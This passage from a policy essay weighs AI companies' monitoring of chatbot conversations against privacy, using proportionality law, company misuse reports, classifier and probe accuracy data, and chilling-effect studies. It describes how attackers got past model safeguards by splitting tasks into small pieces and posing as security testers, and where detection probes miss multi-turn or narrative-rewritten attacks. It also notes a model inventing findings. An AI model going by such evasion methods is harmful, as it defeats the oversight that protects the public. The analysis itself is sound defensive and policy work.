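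The Court listed eight matters that national law must define clearly:

1. the grounds for authorizing bulk interception
2. the circumstances in which the agency may intercept a person's communications
3. the procedure for authorization
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
5. the precautions for sharing it
6. the limits on how long interception and storage last, and the rules for deletion
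7. supervision by an independent authority
8. independent review afterward, with power to correct violations

Milford (2021) explains that governments have wide discretion over whether to use bulk interception but less over the safeguards. Some judges of the European Court of Human Rights thought the safeguards were too weak, because the eight criteria list topics for legislation without setting minimum standards. Another separate opinion raised the question of whether the theft of a wallet and a mobile phone would be serious enough to justify interception. The Independent's *Judge warns of electronic ‘Big Brother’ across Europe* reported a dissenting judge's view that the ruling had shifted the balance between privacy and security.

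The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticized the Court for no longer following *Digital Rights Ireland*, which treated access to stored data as an intrusion separate from storing it. If access is a separate intrusion, a company with good reasons to store chats still needs another reason each time an employee opens one.

### Things with no common measure

Schlink argues, despite his apple-tree example, that no objective standard exists for weighing privacy against public health or freedom against safety. Grimm reports that Schlink would let courts balance interests when they review the police, but would leave it to elected politicians to balance them in legislation.

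Grimm replies that a court without the fourth question would have to uphold a law that let police kill someone to save property when nothing else would work. He also thinks judges can make the comparison more manageable by asking how deeply a measure intrudes, how serious and likely the danger is, and how much the measure would reduce it, instead of weighing abstractions such as "privacy" and "security." This reply is convincing for extreme cases but helps less with close ones, such as whether to store flagged chats for one year or two, where well-informed people may agree on every fact and still disagree.

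### Deference to claims of emergency

The proportionality test is of little use if judges accept a government's claim of grave danger without question, and courts often defer when the evidence is uncertain. In its 1978 *Kalkar* decision on a new type of nuclear reactor, Germany's Constitutional Court declined to replace parliament's judgment of the risks with its own, but it required parliament to monitor the technology's development and amend the law if necessary. Schlink describes a more general approach, in which courts demand stronger proof when a measure restricts an important freedom for a minor purpose, and less when the purpose is important and the loss of freedom is small.

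Neither answer fully solves the problem for catastrophic misuse, because preventing it is always an important purpose and much of the evidence is secret. The Siracusa Principles at least reject treating the authorities' own judgment as conclusive. The most practical way to apply that rule is to have an independent body review the secret evidence.

### Very large but improbable harms

Suppose an attack would kill ten million people, and monitoring reduces its yearly chance by one in a million. Monitoring then saves ten lives a year on average. If someone imagines an attack that would kill a billion people instead, the same calculation gives 1,000 lives a year, although nobody has learned anything new about the danger. A supporter of monitoring can therefore justify almost any intrusion by imagining a larger disaster.

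One reply is to demand evidence for the probability as well as the harm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, German police searched for hidden terrorists by comparing records on millions of people, including students, but found none. In 2006 the Constitutional Court ruled that such a search requires facts that point to a concrete danger, not just a general threat of terrorism. A more serious harm lowers the probability that the police must show, but never to zero. Under a strict version of this rule, the first sign of a biological attack might come too late to stop it.

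Another reply is that surveillance could also lead to an unlikely disaster. A future government might use stored private conversations to persecute its opponents, and a calculation that includes unlikely attacks should include that risk too.

Fixed limits offer the firmest protection. A 2005 German law allowed the defense minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. As quoted in *Identifying German Legal Approaches to Terror*, the law required that the plane was about to be used against human lives and that no other defense remained. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2006. It held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save others, because human dignity is absolute under the German constitution. A limit like this can forbid an action that would save more people than it kills. Its defenders accept this because they believe some ways of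 treating people are wrong however many lives they save, and because frightened officials may misjudge how many lives are at stake.

Few rights have absolute protection, and privacy is not on the Siracusa Principles' list of rights that governments can never suspend. Fixed limits would therefore rule out only extreme measures, such as general police access to chats. Most questions about monitoring would still depend on weighing its benefits against the harm to privacy.

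### Why a company can use a test written for states

Constitutions and human rights treaties mainly bind governments. The proportionality test itself does not bind AI companies, though some statutes do. Users can also leave a company more easily than a country, and the company has a legitimate interest in preventing misuse of its product.

The reasoning behind the test nevertheless extends to private conduct. Schlink introduces it with the example of a man who takes his neighbor's car without permission and drives his own pregnant wife to the hospital. To judge him, we would ask whether he needed that car and what harm he caused, even though both men are private individuals. Childress and colleagues write that private groups have more freedom than the state to pursue public health, but must still respect privacy and confidentiality. In Germany, constitutional rights also influence the law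 between private parties, and Grimm explains that the state may have to protect people's rights against private threats. Such a duty could cover threats from both attackers who use AI and companies that intrude on their users.

A company arguably needs to meet a higher standard of proof than a legislature. Courts defer to legislatures partly because voters elected them to make difficult choices, which isn't true of an AI company. An AI company also profits from its product and may prefer cheaper monitoring to a system that better protects privacy.

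The requirement that a law authorize any limit on a right is the hardest to apply to a company, because a company can't pass laws. In Canada, a government policy can count as law if it is binding, general, precise enough for people to follow and accessible to the public, but internal guidelines do not count. A company could meet a similar standard by publishing its monitoring rules and committing to them in its contract with users. A confidential manual for reviewers would not be enough, however careful it was.

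## Which misuse is serious enough to justify monitoring

Under the proportionality test, a company needs an aim important enough to justify examining everyone's conversations. "Preventing misuse" is too vague to qualify, because it covers everything from nerve gas to insults. The best argument for monitoring starts with the gravest misuse and has five premises:

1. Some misuse of AI models could kill or injure a very large number of people.
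2. The models give real help with it, beyond what people could get elsewhere.
3. Refusals and checks of single exchanges miss part of it.
4. Records linked across conversations and accounts reveal some of what those checks miss.
5. Often only the developer can see those records.

If all five premises are true of some kind of misuse, preventing it is important enough to pass the first step of the test. Recent evidence supports some premises much better than others, and for most of the misuse that companies look for, at least one premise is false.

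### How much the models help

Biological weapons would be dangerous even without AI. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on how people have abused Claude, some strains of bird flu have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections. Almost nobody is immune to them, but they don't yet spread easily between people. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs.

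It is harder to establish how much AI adds. Anthropic considered its 2025 models well short of being able to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology. In August 2026 it judged that Claude Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon "significant uplift," meaning capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. The model's *System Card* (2026), which reports Anthropic's safety tests, concludes that it can help with known weapons but not with novel ones. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about novel weapons for a later model, Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, noted that this conclusion depended on labor-intensive evaluations that outsiders can't easily repeat.

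In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio found that OpenAI's newest model was highly capable in biology but not distinctly better than earlier ones. An early version, tested without its separate classifiers, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI corrected this before release, and versions with all their safeguards refused every time.

None of these tests involved anyone making a weapon. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model modified the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A real attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, so it is plausible but unproven that current models would make a biological attack much more likely to succeed.

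The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI saw no sign that its models were giving attackers new offensive capabilities. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that, in tests led by experts, the model found such flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating for cybersecurity but a lower one, "High," for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places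 GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

### Whether dangerous users would simply switch models

Critics object that monitoring will drive dangerous users to open-weight models and leave only innocent people under observation. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot see the conversations.

Some users already combine commercial AI services with models they run themselves. Anthropic found a Chinese military researcher using a self-hosted model alongside Claude to build software that chooses targets for jamming and air strikes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The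 wider operation used Chinese models that it ran itself.

But other users have gone to great trouble to keep using Claude. After Anthropic banned a platform that supplied Claude to virologists in countries where the company offers no service, the operator returned within days. People would probably not do this if a free model served them equally well, although this operator also wanted Claude for ordinary programming. Anthropic's safeguards also limited one bird flu researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that these gave mainly clerical help.

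The objection therefore limits the benefit of monitoring without eliminating it. As in the Canadian case on sex offenders, monitoring should be judged by the extra protection it provides, which here depends on how much more capable the monitored models are than the best ones available without monitoring. Once an open-weight model can help with a particular weapon equally well, monitoring for that weapon will mainly catch people too careless to switch. A company should then reconsider whether the remaining benefit justifies the intrusion.

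### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed public example of misuse that checks on individual exchanges missed. In mid-September 2025 the company detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

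The hackers split their attacks into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and told Claude they worked for security firms testing clients' defenses. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it.

The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, so monitoring limited the campaign but did not prevent it. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so it is impossible to judge how long it ran undetected.

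The case is good evidence that linked records can reveal misuse that isn't visible in a single exchange. Çıtak (2025) explains in *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals* that even a request to translate a text, change some code or build a website can be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Anthropic also concluded that checking each exchange and immediately discarding it is not enough, and introduced 30-day storage for its most capable models. But the hackers stole information, and Anthropic reported no deaths. The case shows how someone might conceal an attack on a power grid, but it isn't evidence that anyone has attempted one with Claude.

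### Biology, missiles and romance scams

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from the previous nine months, including five in biology. In May a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity better. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute. When Anthropic investigated, it found a platform for virologists that had reached Claude partly through a service with zero data retention.

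Another customer used Claude to write a complete application for research on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the research aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other cases involved venoms and toxins that might become painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a scientist's intent in such work, and that only verified users should have access to its most advanced biological capabilities.

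These cases support monitoring less strongly than the espionage campaign does. In the chikungunya case, a check of a single exchange blocked the dangerous request and started the investigation. Linked records then showed who the researchers were and where they worked, but not what they intended. Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

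The evidence from conventional weapons is stronger. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, one of which had a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but missed others, partly because the group spread its work over many sessions. The group test-fired a rocket and, when the test apparently failed, returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic later banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that it could use without Claude.

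OpenAI's February 2026 report contains nothing comparable. Its cases are scams, attempts at social engineering and covert political influence. One Cambodian network posed as a dating agency to defraud young Indonesian men, and its messages suggested it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time. OpenAI could not verify the network's apparent income of thousands of dollars a day.

Hacking also accounts for many bans. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Most of the misuse companies have publicly described is therefore far less serious than the danger that best justifies monitoring.

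### Whether the companies exaggerate

AI companies can benefit from frightening stories about misuse. A model that hackers want sounds powerful, and a threat can justify storing more data or restricting competitors. Anthropic lists unauthorized copying of Claude's abilities by Chinese companies as a harm, alongside biological misuse. It argues that copied models lack Claude's safeguards and can help with dangerous tasks. That may be true, but Anthropic would want to stop competitors from copying Claude even if the copies were safe. Outsiders also can't easily check Anthropic's reports of misuse. AI CERTs reported that some researchers urged caution about the espionage campaign because there was little independent validation.

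Some details make deliberate exaggeration less likely. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had invented findings during the espionage campaign and claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, which makes its product look worse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that the campaign seemed to have reached relatively small audiences. Outside sources also occasionally support the companies' accounts. Anthropic described Russian spies who attacked guests through hotel Wi-Fi, and Microsoft had published its own account of the same method two months earlier.

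The companies also have a reason to understate danger, because strict safeguards annoy paying customers. Anthropic described Fable 5's potential help with weapons in August 2026, and in the same announcement loosened its biology classifiers enough to cut interruptions by about 85 percent. A company's account of a threat is therefore useful, but it should not be the only evidence for a new intrusion on privacy. Independent tests like SecureBio's can measure what a model can do, but an outside body would need access to the records to check what users did.

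### What only the developer can see

Anthropic argues that AI companies can see threats that governments cannot. In one of the toxin cases, the researcher asked Claude to describe a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vaguely in official progress reports, so Anthropic may have learned more than the officials who received the reports. Someone planning a biological attack might also leave few traces outside their chatbot conversations until they bought materials.

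This argument is less persuasive for other crimes. Companies can detect intruders in their own networks, and fraud victims can go to the police. The FBI had publicly warned about a fake-lawyer scam that OpenAI also found on ChatGPT. And an AI developer sees only what people do with its own models.

Monitoring can also show a developer data about people who never accepted its terms of service, which weakens the argument that accepting the terms is enough to justify monitoring. Anthropic discovered that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days. One user, whom Anthropic thought probably belonged to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras. Neither the user nor the person on camera had accepted Anthropic's terms. Users who have accepted the terms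 may also paste in messages from friends who haven't.

Consent also means more when people can negotiate. Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule in June 2026 and announced an alternative for businesses in September after some of them objected, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. But a person with an ordinary account can only accept the terms or leave. Clear terms are still valuable because they tell users about monitoring and make it fairer to ban those who break the rules, but they cannot show that the monitoring is justified.

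### Ranking misuse by severity

The strength of the case for monitoring a kind of misuse depends on how badly it hurts people, how many it hurts, and whether anyone can undo the harm. The table applies these criteria to five broad classes of misuse.

| Misuse | Likely victims | Can anyone undo the harm? | Does catastrophic risk justify monitoring for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty weapons | Thousands to millions | No | Yes |
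| Attacks on infrastructure | A few to millions | Service can return, but the dead cannot | Only if an attack could endanger many lives or cause very large damage |
| Violence against individuals | Usually one or a few | Often not | No |
| Fraud | Many, mostly through separate losses | Partly | No |
| Offensive or political speech | Hard to identify | Often, through exposure or reply | No |

Cases within each class vary widely in severity. The Yemeni missile program could have done a great deal of damage, but Anthropic also banned a Chinese user who was drafting a proposal for a system to protect ships from torpedoes. Anthropic may have good reasons not to help a foreign navy, but such a system doesn't obviously risk a catastrophe. In biology, a virus that spreads between people is much more dangerous than a venom that harms only those exposed to it. Research that makes such a virus more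 contagious is a reasonable target for monitoring even if the scientists mean well, because the virus could escape from a laboratory.

"Cyberattack" is also too broad. Criminals who broke into an energy company claimed that they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes. If someone could use that access to disrupt a city's power supply, preventing it would be a strong reason for monitoring. But these criminals mostly stole data and demanded money, which is serious but not catastrophic.

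### Where the justification stops

The strongest argument for examining everyone in advance is that the first biological attack could already be a catastrophe, so society can't wait for it to happen. Fraud is different because victims can complain, banks can sometimes recover money, and investigators can use one scam to stop the next. Its total cost can still be very large. Anthropic found a network of dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A company may therefore look for fraud too, but it has to justify that search separately and should start with evidence that is less private, such as payment records and reports from victims.

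The argument that monitoring is justified to prevent mass casualties does not apply to violence against one person, even though such violence can be just as irreversible and preventing a murder is important. A company that comes across a credible threat should respond, and may sometimes need to tell the police. Searching every conversation for signs of violence goes further and needs its own justification.

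Companies will be tempted to ignore these limits because adding another category to an existing classifier takes little work. If a company stores chats for 30 days to catch weapon builders, its fraud team will soon want to use them too. Singapore's closed list of serious offenses is a good model for preventing this. The company should publish a short list of catastrophic harms and use the searches and records those harms justify for no other purpose. A reviewer who finds a scam while checking for a weapon could still close the account, but should not search other people's chats for scams.

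Political speech is the clearest case of use that does not justify monitoring. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that wrote social media comments blaming AI data centers for higher electricity prices. OpenAI banned them for covert manipulation but acknowledged that the debate was legitimate. Many Americans sincerely make the same complaint, and OpenAI needs data centers for its own business, so searching private chats for that complaint would mean looking for the company's critics. OpenAI can act against fake accounts based on how they operate, whatever opinion they promote.

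## Detection accuracy and the harm to innocent users

Monitoring for catastrophic misuse would easily pass the second question of the Canadian proportionality test, which is only whether a measure may help. It is harder to say how much monitoring would help, because almost all users are innocent. When misuse is rare enough, even a very accurate detector flags far more innocent users than guilty ones, so what the company does to the people it flags by mistake matters a lot.

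### Sensitivity, false positives and predictive value

A detector's sensitivity is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Researchers can measure both on labeled conversations. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation wants to know how likely the flag is to be correct. That probability, the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is the share of all items that are harmful.

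Bayes' formula connects these quantities. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, then

PPV = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The top of the fraction is the share of all items that are harmful and flagged. The bottom adds the share that are harmless but flagged by mistake. When b is tiny, most flagged items are harmless because harmless items vastly outnumber harmful ones.

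Most detectors produce a score, and the company chooses how high a score must be to trigger a flag. Lowering this threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people.

### How text classifiers and probes work

A text classifier is often a language model that reads a conversation and scores how likely the conversation is to break a rule. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers Anthropic developed to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked the user's request and the model's reply separately, but the newer one reads them together because some replies look harmless out of context.

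Having a second language model read everything takes a lot of computation. An activation probe is a detector that needs much less, because it uses numbers the main model has already computed. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for each one. These activations contain a lot of information about what the text means. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that such probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the main model's size.

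Companies can combine probes with text classifiers, as Anthropic's newer system does. A probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower second stage, which uses both a probe and a text classifier. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for its predecessor. Since nearly all of that traffic was presumably harmless, these figures are close to the false-positive rates.

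### Reflection AI's cyber probe

In November 2026 Reflection AI, which makes the Beam language model, published a probe that detects when a model is helping with a cyberattack. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe the probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They trained it on 52,387 traces. A trace is the full record of a session in which a model works as an agent, including the user's messages, the model's reasoning and the commands it runs. The probe updates a running memory at each token, so its score also reflects what came earlier in the session.

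Another language model divided the traces into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labeled each chunk harmful or harmless under a written policy. The team then tested the probe on 6,282 other traces, with its threshold set to flag at most 5 percent of the benign traces in a separate validation set. At that threshold the probe detected 93.1 percent of the harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text, detected 72.7 percent.

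Of the two headline figures, 93.1 percent is a share of chunks and 5 percent is a share of whole traces. The probe flagged 94.1 percent of harmful traces and 5.44 percent of benign ones. At the chunk level, it flagged 93.1 percent of harmful chunks and 10.83 percent of harmless ones. Many of those harmless chunks came from traces that contained misuse elsewhere, and after examining some of them, the researchers suspected that the labels were wrong. With a stricter threshold, the probe flagged only 0.98 percent of benign traces but missed about a fifth of the harmful ones.

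The test was probably easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers excluded chunks that the labeling model could not label consistently. Ambiguous requests are the most likely to get an innocent person flagged, so the true error rate for such requests may be higher.

The probe also caught most of a set of recorded attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. The share of all attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. But the automated attacker had not been run against the probe, so it could not adapt to it. In 28 percent of the harmful traces, the first flag came after the first harmful chunk, which is soon enough to start an investigation but may be too late to block the help. Alfano and colleagues also say that a probe for biological weapons would need its own training data and tests, so the 93.1 percent figure doesn't apply to the danger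 that best justifies monitoring.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for cyberattacks in prompts that might run to a million tokens. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of the attacks in very long prompts, because a few suspicious lines barely changed the average across thousands of ordinary ones. Tests with short questions can hide this problem. The team's preferred probe, which takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result, missed only 3 percent of the same attacks.

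No method was best at everything. The preferred probe missed 9 percent of short attack requests, 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns, and 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a narrative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model reading the same prompts, missed 9, 14 and 21 percent, respectively.

When the two methods are combined, the probe passes prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high ones, and the language model classifies the rest. With the language model processing about 8 percent of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Informed by this work, Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into Gemini.

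To choose a threshold, the team had to decide how bad each kind of error was. They weighted a false flag on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false flag on a harmless security question. They reasoned that attacks are very rare and that occasionally flagging a security question is acceptable. These weights are defensible for a filter that blocks an answer, but they reflect a judgment about who should bear the errors, and a security researcher might well disagree.

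### Ten harmful items in a million

Suppose a company checks a million items, ten of them harmful, with a sensitivity of 93.1 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The two rates are Reflection AI's headline figures, treated here as if both counted the same kind of item. The check flags about 9 of the harmful items and 50,000 harmless ones. At five minutes each, reviewing the flagged items would take more than 4,000 hours.

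Now suppose an independent second check, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, examines everything the first check flagged. About 8 true flags and 500 false ones remain, and the reviewer needs about 42 hours to review them. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

| Harmful items per million | True and false flags after one check | PPV | True and false flags after two checks | PPV |
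|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 50,000 | 0.002% | 0.8 and 500 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 9 and 50,000 | 0.02% | 8 and 500 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 931 and 49,950 | 1.8% | 838 and 500 | 63% |

In the middle row, fewer than one flag in 60 is correct even after two good checks. A person who reads the roughly 500 flagged conversations still finds eight of the ten harmful ones in a million, far more than they would find by reading 500 at random. The two checks are therefore very useful for deciding what a person should read, but they are far from enough to prove anything about a particular user.

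The same two checks would be right most of the time if harmful items were a hundred times more common. Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to reality, and the companies may not know either, because they can't count the misuse they miss. Anthropic's flag rate suggests a rough upper limit on how common such misuse is. If its newer classifiers flag 0.05 percent of exchanges and catch 90 percent of requests for help with weapons, at most about one exchange in 1,800 is such a request, and the true share could be thousands of times lower.

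Assuming that the checks are independent is also optimistic. Two detectors will often wrongly flag the same harmless question, especially if both learned from similar examples. If the second check flagged 20 percent of the first one's mistakes instead of 1 percent, 10,000 false flags would remain instead of 500. Human reviewers are not fully independent either, because they know that the software has already flagged the conversation. This dependence can help with real attacks, because the second detector will probably also flag an attack that the first one easily detects. A company can learn how much its checks overlap only by testing them together on real traffic.

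### Who gets flagged by mistake

False flags are not spread evenly among users. Both research teams tested their detectors on ordinary programming work and on harmless questions about security.

| Detector | Ordinary coding | Harmless security questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of Alfano and colleagues | 0.56% | 5.73% |
| Preferred probe of Kramár and colleagues | 0.7% | 6.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% |

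The first column counts whole sessions for Reflection AI's probe and single prompts for the two Google detectors, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But both probes flagged security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding, and the full language model flagged them almost 50 times as often as ordinary coding. The harmless questions in Google's test included requests to explain a well-known data breach and to check code for weaknesses, which are normal tasks for people who defend computer systems.

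There seem to be no comparable public figures for other groups, but the same mechanism should affect anyone whose legitimate interests resemble an attacker's. Biologists who study how a virus evades immunity use much of the same vocabulary as someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic's decision to loosen Fable 5's biology classifiers suggests that the earlier settings blocked a lot of legitimate work. Novelists may ask how a character could poison a reservoir, and attackers can present their requests as fiction, so a developer that tries harder to catch attackers will probably flag more novelists.

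Someone in distress who writes angrily about wanting everyone at work to die may be looking for a way to calm down. A classifier for mass-casualty weapons should ignore such a message, but one that searches for threats of violence might flag it. This is another reason to keep the two searches separate.

False flags also accumulate over time. If errors are independent, a programmer who has 200 sessions a year, each with a 0.56 percent chance of a false flag, has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one. The errors probably cluster, however, so that most programmers never get a flag and a few get many. Banning accounts after several flags would then mostly affect people whose ordinary work looks suspicious. Before counting a new flag against such a user, a company should check whether it has the same innocent explanation as the last one.

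### From a blocked answer to a police visit

The mildest consequence of a false flag is a blocked answer. The user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, and usually loses only time. But even a short delay can harm the public if the user was trying to fix a security flaw before criminals exploited it.

A stored flag can last for years, and a court or an investigator could demand it. If a reviewer opens the conversation, a stranger learns whatever else is in it, such as a diagnosis or an affair, and nobody can undo that. Suspending an account may cut the user off from work that depends on the model, and the user may not know which message led to the suspension or how to answer the accusation.

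A mistaken report to the police can do the most damage. Officers may question the user, search their home or seize their computers, and neighbors or an employer may find out. A police visit can be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis. Clearing the user's name later doesn't undo any of this, and the police may keep a record even if the company deletes its own.

A flag that justifies a mild response may therefore be far too weak for a severe one. Suppose that acting against a real attacker brings a benefit B, acting against an innocent user does harm C, and the probability that the flag is correct is p. Acting does more good than harm on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means that

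p > C / (B + C)

The harm to an innocent user, C, is small when an answer is blocked, so a positive predictive value (PPV) of 1.6 percent might be good enough. A police visit does much more harm, so it requires a much higher probability that the flag is correct.

B should include only the benefit that an immediate police visit adds over a visit after further checks. If B were the whole benefit of preventing an attack that would kill a million people, the formula would seem to justify sending the police to all 508 flagged users. But the company can read the conversations first, which would clear most of the 500 innocent people with much less harm. The added benefit of an immediate visit is therefore usually very small, unless the conversation suggests that an attack is about to happen.

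### Wikipedia after the 2013 disclosures

Monitoring can also harm people who never trigger a flag, if they stop asking lawful questions because they think someone might be watching. Such chilling effects are hard to prove because researchers have to measure what people did not do. In 1972 the US Supreme Court held that a claim of "subjective 'chill'" could not substitute for a claim of specific harm, and in 2013 it dismissed a challenge to surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA) partly because the feared effects were too speculative.

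Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 let researchers test whether knowing about surveillance deters people from reading about sensitive topics, because many people learned about the NSA's internet surveillance at once. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism-related keywords on a US government list, such as "dirty bomb" and "car bomb." Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid such topics or delete their browser history after reading about them.

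The study used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend line before an event and another after it:

Vₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Aₜ + β₃Mₜ

Vₜ is the number of views in month t. Aₜ is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterward, and Mₜ counts the months since they began. β₁ is the original monthly trend, β₂ is the sudden change in views and β₃ is the change in the trend.

Views fell immediately by more than 30 percent. The article on Hamas distorted this result, because its traffic had risen sharply during two wars in Gaza. Without it, the drop was just under 25 percent, and views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by 15 percent, so Penney attributes roughly 10 percentage points to something specific to the sensitive articles. Penney's comparison group of 34 articles on infrastructure security showed no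 significant drop.

The evidence is fairly good for a sudden effect but weaker for a lasting one. With the Hamas article included, the change in the trend was not statistically significant. The data also end after 14 months. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that Penney counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain part of the gradual decline, though it explains a sudden drop in a single month less well. Penney acknowledges that the study had no true control group, that the data did not show where readers lived, and that some readers may have read the same material elsewhere.

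*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) supports the finding with data on Google searches. Marthews and Tucker tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries before and after the disclosures, and had people rate how sensitive each term was. Penney reports that searches for the sensitive terms fell by about 5 percent. Both studies measured reactions to a government program that dominated the news. Few users have read a company's monitoring rules, so those rules may deter fewer people while they remain obscure.

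### What chatbot users say and do

The evidence on chatbots consists mostly of interviews and surveys. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports on interviews with women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Nine worried that the government could access such conversations, including those about abortion. One imagined a system that combined certain words with the user's IP address to find people in Texas who were looking for this information. These worries can discourage people from asking medical questions even if the company searches only for conversations about weapons, because users can't see what its classifiers flag.

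People nevertheless confide in chatbots. Respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* often discussed sensitive subjects with ChatGPT although they doubted that their chats were private. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 32 percent of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in the subject. According to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*, the company surveyed 1,944 American adults in June 2026, and most of them did not know that most chatbot services train on conversations by default.

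Monitoring may still deter some people despite this openness. Surveys of users leave out people who avoid chatbots, and a user who confides one secret may hold back another. Many respondents also know little about what happens to their chats, so their behavior, like that of the Americans in the HIV studies, may not show how informed people would react.

A better study would repeat Penney's method with chatbots. When Project Lily became public in September 2026, OpenAI could have counted how many conversations dealt with abortion, addiction or extremist movements before and after the news, and compared the change with that for conversations about cooking. Aggregate analysis would allow this without anyone reading the chats. The companies have the data to measure how much their monitoring deters lawful questions, so they should not treat the lack of published evidence as a sign that the harm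 is small.

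## Who stores the conversations and who can read them

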